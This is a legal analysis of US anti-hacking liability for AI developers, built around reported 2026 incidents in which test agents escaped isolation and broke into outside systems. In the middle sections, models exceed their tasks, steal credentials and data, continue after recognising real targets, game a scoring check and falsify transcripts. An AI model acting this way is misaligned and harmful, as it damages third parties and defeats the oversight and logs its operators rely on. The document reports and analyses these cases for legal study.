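# Whether AI companies can be held liable under US anti-hacking laws for unauthorised access by their models

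## The federal anti-hacking statute and the offences it contains

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Congress passed its first version in 1984, rewrote much of it in 1986 and has amended it many times since. The Act makes it a crime to enter other people's computers without permission in a range of circumstances, and it allows some victims to sue the intruder for compensation. All fifty states also have their own computer-crime laws.

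Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with human intruders in mind. In 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies entered outside organisations' systems without permission, mostly during the companies' own tests. Lawyers began to ask whether a company is liable for an intrusion that none of its staff directed, and no court has ruled on the question. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, says the question is difficult because the Act requires particular mental states, which Congress set long before modern AI existed.

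A model is the trained software that turns a prompt into text or other output. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can also take actions on computers. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is whoever runs the model on a given occasion, who may be the developer, a business customer or an individual user. A company testing its own model is both developer and operator. The two are different when other organisations use agents on their own systems, which Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes as increasingly common. Usage varies, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, reserves "operator" for a company that builds a model and also offers it to the public.

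### Why Congress passed the Act

Congressional interest in computer crime goes back at least to the 1970s, so the film *WarGames* (1983), with which many accounts of the Act begin, probably gets too much credit. In the film, a teenager gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, believing it to be a game. After watching it at Camp David, President Reagan reportedly asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen (*Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer; Berris, 2023).

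In 1983 a group of adolescents, the "414 Gang", broke into the computer system of the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the 1986 bill, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), they gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients and could have altered the doses. Prosecutors had to charge computer intrusions under theft or embezzlement laws, and the Justice Department complained of forcing "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft". Nobody lost money in the hospital break-in, and a person who copies a file leaves the original in place, so theft laws fit such cases poorly.

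The 1984 law covered only classified information, financial records and government computers. In 1986 Congress added offences of fraud, damage and password trafficking, but the Committee still wanted federal law to apply only where the computers belonged to the federal government or certain financial institutions, or where the crime crossed state lines. It left other computer crimes to the states.

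Congress later abandoned that restraint. It created the right to sue in 1994, and two years later it extended the ban on obtaining information to private computers generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) justified this extension by the spread of computers into transport, power supply and telecommunications. The Act now applies to any "protected computer", which covers every machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including machines outside the United States. Courts read this to mean any computer connected to the internet. The limit that mattered most to the senators of 1986 therefore excludes almost no computers in an AI case, since any machine that an agent can reach over the internet is a protected computer.

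### One text for prosecutors and private claimants

The Act is a single section of the U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. Subsection (a) lists seven groups of offences, and subsection (c) sets the punishments. Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" bring a civil claim, subject to conditions on the kind of harm and a two-year time limit.

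Because that provision requires a "violation", a company suing over an intrusion has to prove that the defendant committed one of the offences in subsection (a), including the required mental state, just as a prosecutor would. The standard of proof is lower, however. A civil claimant need only show that its version is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Courts must give the Act's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, and Berris notes that most published decisions on the Act come from civil suits. The first ruling on what "intentionally accesses" means for an AI agent may well come from a private dispute, and that interpretation would also apply in criminal cases.

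Corporations count as "persons" under the Act. A company cannot be imprisoned, so in practice the criminal penalty is a fine. The maximum for an organisation is $500,000 for a felony and $200,000 for the Act's misdemeanours, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. On conviction, the court must also order the offender to forfeit personal property used to commit the violation. Read literally, this requirement could cover the servers on which a model ran.

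### Acts and mental states

Most crimes combine an act with a mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. A person who walks off with someone else's suitcase has performed the act of theft, but she is not guilty of theft if she honestly believed the suitcase was hers. Each offence in the CFAA likewise combines an act with what the defendant intended, knew or disregarded.

Criminal lawyers arrange mental states on a ladder. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about sentences for gun offenders, contains a convenient statement of its four rungs, and driving illustrates them all:

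- **Purpose.** The person consciously desires the result. A driver sees an enemy on a crossing and steers at him.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not she wants it. A driver late for a flight ploughs through a packed crossing. She would much prefer to hit nobody, but she knows she will.
- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. A driver speeds down a crowded street, aware of the danger and hoping for the best. The chance of a collision can be far below 50%.
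- **Negligence.** The person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. A driver absorbed in conversation does not notice that the street has filled with people.

What separates the last two is awareness. The reckless driver saw the risk and the negligent one missed it.

For access to a computer, the CFAA mostly requires intent, the most demanding mental state. The 1984 text punished a person who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization; the U.S. Congress' *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) replaced the word with "intentionally". The Senate Judiciary Committee worried in 1986 that "knowingly" could cover a user who properly signs on to a terminal and then stumbles into someone else's files, because he had knowingly signed on and a jury might infer that he was practically certain such a mistake could follow. The Committee wanted to reach only people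 whose "conscious objective" was to enter without permission, and to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access.

The Committee added, however, that someone who gets in by accident should withdraw at once, and that if he deliberately stays, his intrusion becomes an intentional crime from that moment. An AI engineer who carelessly leaves a test environment open to the internet resembles the person the Committee meant to spare, but one who finds the company's agent inside a stranger's server and lets it carry on does not. A committee report is not law, but courts interpreting the Act have quoted this one repeatedly.

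### The offences that could fit a model's intrusion

Three of the seven groups are unlikely to matter here because they concern passing on or keeping national security secrets, trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and extortion. The other four contain six offences that an agent's intrusion might fit. Two phrases recur in these offences. A person acts "without authorization" when they have no permission to enter the computer at all, and "exceeds authorized access" when they may enter it but obtain or alter information that is off limits to them. The Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

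| Offence | Act | Mental state | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) Obtaining information | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intent as to the access | The person obtains information from a protected computer |
| (a)(3) Federal computers | Accessing a nonpublic computer of a federal department or agency without authorization | Intent as to the access | None if the computer is for government use only; otherwise an effect on the government's use of it |
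| (a)(4) Fraud | Accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and the person obtains something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) Intentional damage | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowledge as to the transmission; intent as to the damage | Unauthorised damage to a protected computer |
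| (a)(5)(B) Reckless damage | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intent as to the access; recklessness as to the damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) Other damage | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intent as to the access; none as to the damage | Damage and loss |

Paragraph (a)(2)(C) is the broadest. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 1996 that merely reading information counts as obtaining it, so an intruder need not copy or remove anything. The intruder also need not want the information for any particular purpose. In *United States v. Willis* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the only intent the prosecution has to prove is intent to gain unauthorised access. An agent that opens one file on a stranger's server without authorisation therefore meets every element of the offence except the mental state. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour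 with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with a maximum of five years, if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted in furtherance of another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor would probably argue that a company that tests models in order to sell them acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The company could reply that any gain came from the test rather than the break-in.

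Paragraph (a)(3) is a simple trespass offence. It applies even if an agent takes no information and does no damage, but only if the agent gets into a nonpublic federal computer. Prosecutors seldom use it because (a)(2) covers most of the same conduct and carries heavier penalties.

Fraud under (a)(4) is harder to apply to AI agents. One federal court has described intent to defraud as a specific intent to deceive or cheat, usually for financial gain. In *United States v. Czubinski* (1997), an appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had looked through confidential records out of curiosity, because the information was of no use to him in any fraudulent scheme. An agent that logs in with stolen credentials deceives somebody in a loose sense, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person meant to cheat. If the only thing taken is computer time, the offence applies only when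 that time is worth more than $5,000 in a year. Congress set this threshold in 1996, after hackers had run password-cracking programs on Cray supercomputers. An agent that took over a cluster of AI chips could exceed it quickly.

The three damage offences depend on two similar terms, "damage" and "loss". "Damage" means impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, as when an intruder deletes files or floods a server until it stops responding. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the affected data or systems. In 1996 the Committee illustrated the difference with an intruder who alters a log-on program to copy passwords, collects the passwords, and then restores the original program. The intruder has arguably caused no damage, but every user must change passwords and the administrator must secure the system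 again.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) is the only offence in the table that does not require unauthorised access. An employee who is authorised to use a network commits the offence if he releases a virus there. But the paragraph requires intent to cause the damage itself, so it is hard to apply to a developer whose agent caused damage nobody intended.

Lawyers writing about the 2026 incidents have focused most on (a)(5)(B), the only one of the six offences that mentions recklessness. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could face exposure under it if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards, directs the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks. Their argument is persuasive on recklessness, because such a company would have knowingly taken a serious risk, but (a)(5)(B) applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires the access to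 be intentional. A developer that knowingly takes the risk of using an insecure test environment is reckless about whether its agent will get into someone else's computer, and no offence in the CFAA punishes recklessness about access. To use (a)(5)(B), a prosecutor must first show that somebody intended the unauthorised entry and that the law treats this intent as the company's.

The structure deliberately reflects the Committee's view that "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". An outsider who chooses to break in bears the risk of whatever follows, and how far he is at fault for the damage affects only the punishment. Reckless damage carries up to five years in prison for a first offence if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and up to one year otherwise. Even accidental damage is a misdemeanour under (a)(5)(C)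 if the break-in also causes loss. Someone who never chose to break in commits neither offence, however much damage results.

Suppose that an agent in a security test gets onto the internet, exploits a flaw in a hospital's server, reads a patient database and deletes the server's logs to save space. Reading the database satisfies the result in (a)(2)(C). The deletion is damage, and the hospital's bill for investigators is loss. A prosecutor would have little trouble proving the acts and results for four of the six offences, but would still need a defendant who legally counts as having done these things and who had the required state of mind.

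### Attempt and conspiracy

Subsection (b) extends the Act to anyone who attempts or conspires to commit one of these offences. An intruder stopped by a firewall can therefore still be charged with attempt, and the penalties are largely the same as for the completed crime. Both charges require at least the mental state that the completed crime does. A person attempts a crime only if she means to commit it. For conspiracy, as Just Security explains, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement and intended the underlying crime to take place. Engineers who agree only to run a risky test have not conspired to break into a hospital's computers.

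### The order of the questions

For an intrusion by an AI agent, these elements raise five questions: (1) who accessed the computer (the company, the person running the model, or no legal person); (2) whether the access was without authorization; (3) whether the defendant had the mental state that the particular offence requires; (4) what harm followed; and (5) who may bring the case, a federal prosecutor or the victim. For every offence in the table except (a)(5)(A), which requires causing a transmission rather than access, a developer that wins on any of the first three has not committed the offence, however large the victim's losses.

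## What the models did in 2026

Most public knowledge of the 2026 intrusions comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Readers can partly check OpenAI's account of the largest intrusion against two other investigations. The victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, investigated the attack before it knew who was behind it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. METR, which evaluates AI models, took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text.

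### The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

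OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without several protections that its customers' versions have. In its first public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had left out its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The agents also ran without the standard instructions that encourage customers' agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI relied instead on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service.

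OpenAI instructed the models to pursue advanced exploitation against practice software inside the test, and describes everything they did outside it as unintended. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Many of these agents had a task they could not complete. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

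Agents had left the test environment before. In May, during training runs, they began leaving notes for each other in the package service, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw "instances of disallowed internet access". In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. Staff then discovered the takeover, shut down the compromised system, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

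The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others to use. On July 11 agents combined credentials like these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems and began running commands on its production servers, the machines that serve its users. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

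By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of these server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied rows from private datasets, taken a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They started their own programs on Hugging Face's machines and modified a private code repository, although the change they proposed never went into use. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets.

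Others besides Hugging Face could also have claims. The agents used four accounts on four other services, two only to read data, one to store data and one as a relay and staging point. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company's platform, though Modal says the platform itself was not breached.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led staff to investigate, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. After the two companies compared their findings, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and said so publicly on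 July 21.

OpenAI's July statement that its security team discovered the activity "internally" is accurate but incomplete, because the alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a talk in which Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee complained that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". That failure may help OpenAI under the CFAA because, on the company's account, nobody there knew about the Hugging Face intrusion until the agents had gone, so nobody knowingly let it continue.

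### What the published figures count

Reports of the attack give very different numbers because they count different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each a single run of a model. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used a message board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of those, all runs of two models, went on to attack Hugging Face. The figure of more than 70,000 is the number of messages and files that agents posted on the board, many of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

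Hugging Face reported tens of thousands of automated actions on its side over a weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

METR and OpenAI also date the end of the attack differently. METR describes the attack, on the weekend of July 11 and 12, as winding down on the 12th, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI extends it to July 13 because agents were still using stolen credentials that day. A claimant could try to argue that the relevant period began much earlier. On May 13 an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file, and on May 26 other agents used such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July attack, but each episode involved somebody else's credentials.

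The accounts also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI said in July that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. According to METR, the attack seems mainly to have been a search for information about the scoring program, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. METR's explanation is more convincing, because the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. On either account, they were interested in Hugging Face's property only as a means of passing the test.

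A court would need to treat the transcripts with some care. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. An expert witness would need to explain how both statements can be true.

### Anthropic's four incidents

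OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on July 23. Anthropic found three intrusions by the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made these cases public on July 30, and a longer assessment published by the company in September added a fourth.

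All four cases happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers, had built the environments. Anthropic did not tell the models which systems were off limits. It told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them. Anthropic says neither company knew this until the July review. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, though the models in the first three cases to come to light had kept their safety training.

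The earliest case, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it entered an outsider's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it used up its computing allowance.

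In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. In all four runs, it continued after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, which was available for about an hour. One of the systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to enter a live database. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

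The fourth, an internal research model, lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It then scanned about 9,000 other machines, broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts.

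In July Anthropic said the first three cases were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had believed "arguably reasonably" that everything was simulated. By September it had withdrawn much of that defence. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic now attributes the intrusions to biased reasoning and "recklessness". It had described milder forms of these in reports on earlier models. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean the models' readiness to do harm in pursuit of a task, whereas the legal term would apply to what Anthropic or its staff knew and disregarded.

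Mythos 5 was also involved in a case where Anthropic was the developer but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the operator. In August the Institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this time the model was given internet access deliberately.

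### Meta and Google

Irregular's environments also caused problems for two other developers. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently" let the model onto the internet (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

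Two days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The letter also says the models tried to get onto the internet from several test environments and succeeded. That is true of OpenAI's agents but not of the others. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that the Meta and Anthropic cases began with configuration errors that left the internet accessible.

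Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google did not confirm this until September 18. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Irregular ran the test, whose fictional target again shared a name with a real company. The model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two, then stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular says that the internet access was unintentional and that it notified the developers in late July. However, a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for the tests, which typically did involve internet access. If so, any lawsuit will involve a dispute over what each company understood about the connection.

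Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini retrieved no information. This would help Google defend against the charge of obtaining information, but only if the model also read nothing after gaining access.

### Government systems

The Australian case differs from all of these because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's Medicare health scheme. The agent bypassed security controls to reach confidential files, according to *Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal* (Kitson, 2026), but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without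 authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that it did not reach individuals' medical records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A claimant would quote that sentence, but a court would decide for itself what "without authorization" means in the CFAA. The Act can cover computers abroad, so the portal's location need not defeat a claim. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported that on October 2 OpenAI disclosed a hack into another Australian government agency.

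The known American cases are weaker. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. It found that they had read only public information and had not used the Commission's credentials. On the same day Transluce, an AI research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, using rudimentary methods (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found agents misusing other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. Reading public pages is not the CFAA offence of entering a nonpublic federal computer, and a failed hack is a crime only if somebody intended it to succeed. More cases may emerge, as California,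 which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company lost control of its models in more than 80 incidents.

### The incidents compared

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem for OpenAI than for the other developers. Some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal system in June, whereas Anthropic says it did not know its models were connected to the internet. The instructions, however, are a bigger problem for Anthropic. It told its models to break into a computer and set no limits on where they could look. Those instructions were closer to what the models did than a request to research medicine spending was to the Australian breach.

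| Incident | Who ran the model | Instruction | Barrier passed | What it took or changed | What the company knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Exploit flaws in practice software | OpenAI's isolation controls, then Hugging Face's security | Took private code, data and credentials; altered servers and a private repository | Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service in June |
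| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Retrieve a hidden item from a practice machine | An outsider's password protection | Took credentials; read one person's details; changed settings | Says it did not know the internet was open |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | As above | As above | Weak security at a company with a similar name | Took credentials and user data; deleted an account | As above |
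| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | As above | As above | Sign-up checks at PyPI, then a security company's login | Published a malicious package; took credentials; entered a database | As above |
| Anthropic: research model | As above | As above | An unrelated organisation's logins | Took files; installed a remote-control script | As above |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Meta, with Irregular | Complete a cybersecurity test | A software flaw at another company | Meta promised a full account | Calls the internet access inadvertent |
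| Google: Gemini, May | Irregular | Retrieve information from a fictional company | Passwords at three companies | Reportedly took nothing | Irregular calls the internet access unintentional |
| OpenAI: Services Australia, June | OpenAI | Research public spending on medicines | The portal's security controls | Reached confidential files, but no individual medical records | Staff had seen unapproved internet access in other runs in May |
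| OpenAI: US agencies | OpenAI | Training and evaluation tasks | None at the SEC or Census Bureau; the apparent attempt at the Education Department failed | Read public information | Found the activity in a later review |

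## Who accessed the computer: the company, the user or the model

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, so a prosecutor or claimant has to identify a person who did. For an ordinary hacker, this requires evidence of who was at the keyboard. For an AI agent, it is a question of law, because the logs may show exactly which model sent which command without settling whether the computer was accessed by the model, the person who gave it the task, or the company that built it.

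The model is the easiest to rule out. In federal criminal law, "whoever" covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships. The CFAA's own definition of "person" ends with the words "legal or other entity", and a lawyer could try to argue that a model is an "other entity". There would be little point, because a model has no assets to pay a fine or damages and cannot be imprisoned.

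The Act does not define "access". In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system, or a part of one such as a file or folder. That description helps a court decide whether a system was entered, but not who entered it when software carried out the entry. This question came before a federal appeals court in 2026, in a dispute about online shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

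In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, described how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

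Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have revealed the Assistant, making the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification. Days later, Amazon sued under the CFAA and section 502, California's anti-hacking law.

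In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant until the case is decided. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. She thought Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

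The appeal judges were unsure which analogy to use. At the hearing in June, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the retailer's computers. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers.

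On August 4, 2026, the court lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, found no precedent that settled the matter. Amazon relied on the court's 2016 *Power Ventures* decision, but the judges in that case had simply assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity's main precedent, *BrandTotal* (2022), concerned a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant appeared to do more than that.

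Smith began with the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. But a company might still enter a computer by means of a tool. The Assistant could not be what "accesses" a computer, since the statute contemplates access by a person and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". For the meaning of "whoever", Smith cited a definition from the federal gun laws and a dictionary. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

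The court supported this conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The usual justification is that people should have fair warning of what is criminal, and that legislatures rather than judges should create crimes. The rule also applies to civil suits under the CFAA. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, Smith wrote, it was novel and far removed from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking. It could also make ordinary shoppers guilty of conspiracy or of aiding Perplexity's unauthorised entry just for switching the Assistant on.

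The ruling is narrow. The judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, based on early evidence, and they wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as tort, and they left open whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. Amazon's section 502 claim failed for the same reason as its federal claim, although the court accepted that California's definition of access might be broader.

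On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 judges. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the three judges had failed to defer to the trial court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Its best point was about a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. In Amazon's account, quoted by MediaPost, Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages, so the user "never chose to visit the Amazon store".

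The court rejected the request for a rehearing on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The decision remains binding on federal trial courts in the nine states, though refusing a rehearing does not mean the court endorsed every step of the original reasoning. The lawsuit continues, and on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling rests heavily on the early record, so new evidence about the servers could change the result.

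### The machine or the person giving the orders

Lawyers disagree about which fact decided the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) treats the system's design as decisive because no Perplexity computer contacted Amazon's servers, so Perplexity did not access them. The firm warns that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts someone else's servers directly rather than through a user's device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, puts more weight on who controlled the tool, saying that "users operate the tool, not Perplexity".

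The second explanation holds up better. The machines are better understood as evidence of who was using the tool. If the owner of the machine that made contact were always the one who accessed the computer, a hacker could escape the Act by routing her attack through a stranger's laptop, and the stranger would become the intruder. Smith also established that Perplexity's servers had not contacted Amazon's, but still asked whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. That question would have been unnecessary if the location of the machines had settled who accessed Amazon's computers.

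Even so, the opinion does not explain how much a software company must direct the access before it counts as the one accessing the computer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), says providers will cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" if they do too much for their users. He compares the problem with an older copyright dispute over remote video recorders, in which the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a person does the accessing, and the challenge is "figuring out which person".

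### When the developer is the only user

OpenAI's July tests involved no separate user like the Comet shopper. OpenAI built the models, set the tasks, started the runs and supplied the computers. If an agent is the tool of whoever puts it to work, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers when its agents broke into them. The agents used an account on another service as a relay, but that should matter no more than it would for a human hacker.

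The 1991 decision in *United States v. Morris* supports this reading. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws. He did not select each machine or operate the program as it got in. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA, treating the program's entries as his. The case shows that a person can access a computer through software that finds its own targets. It is weaker authority against OpenAI, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built its test environment to keep the agents in.

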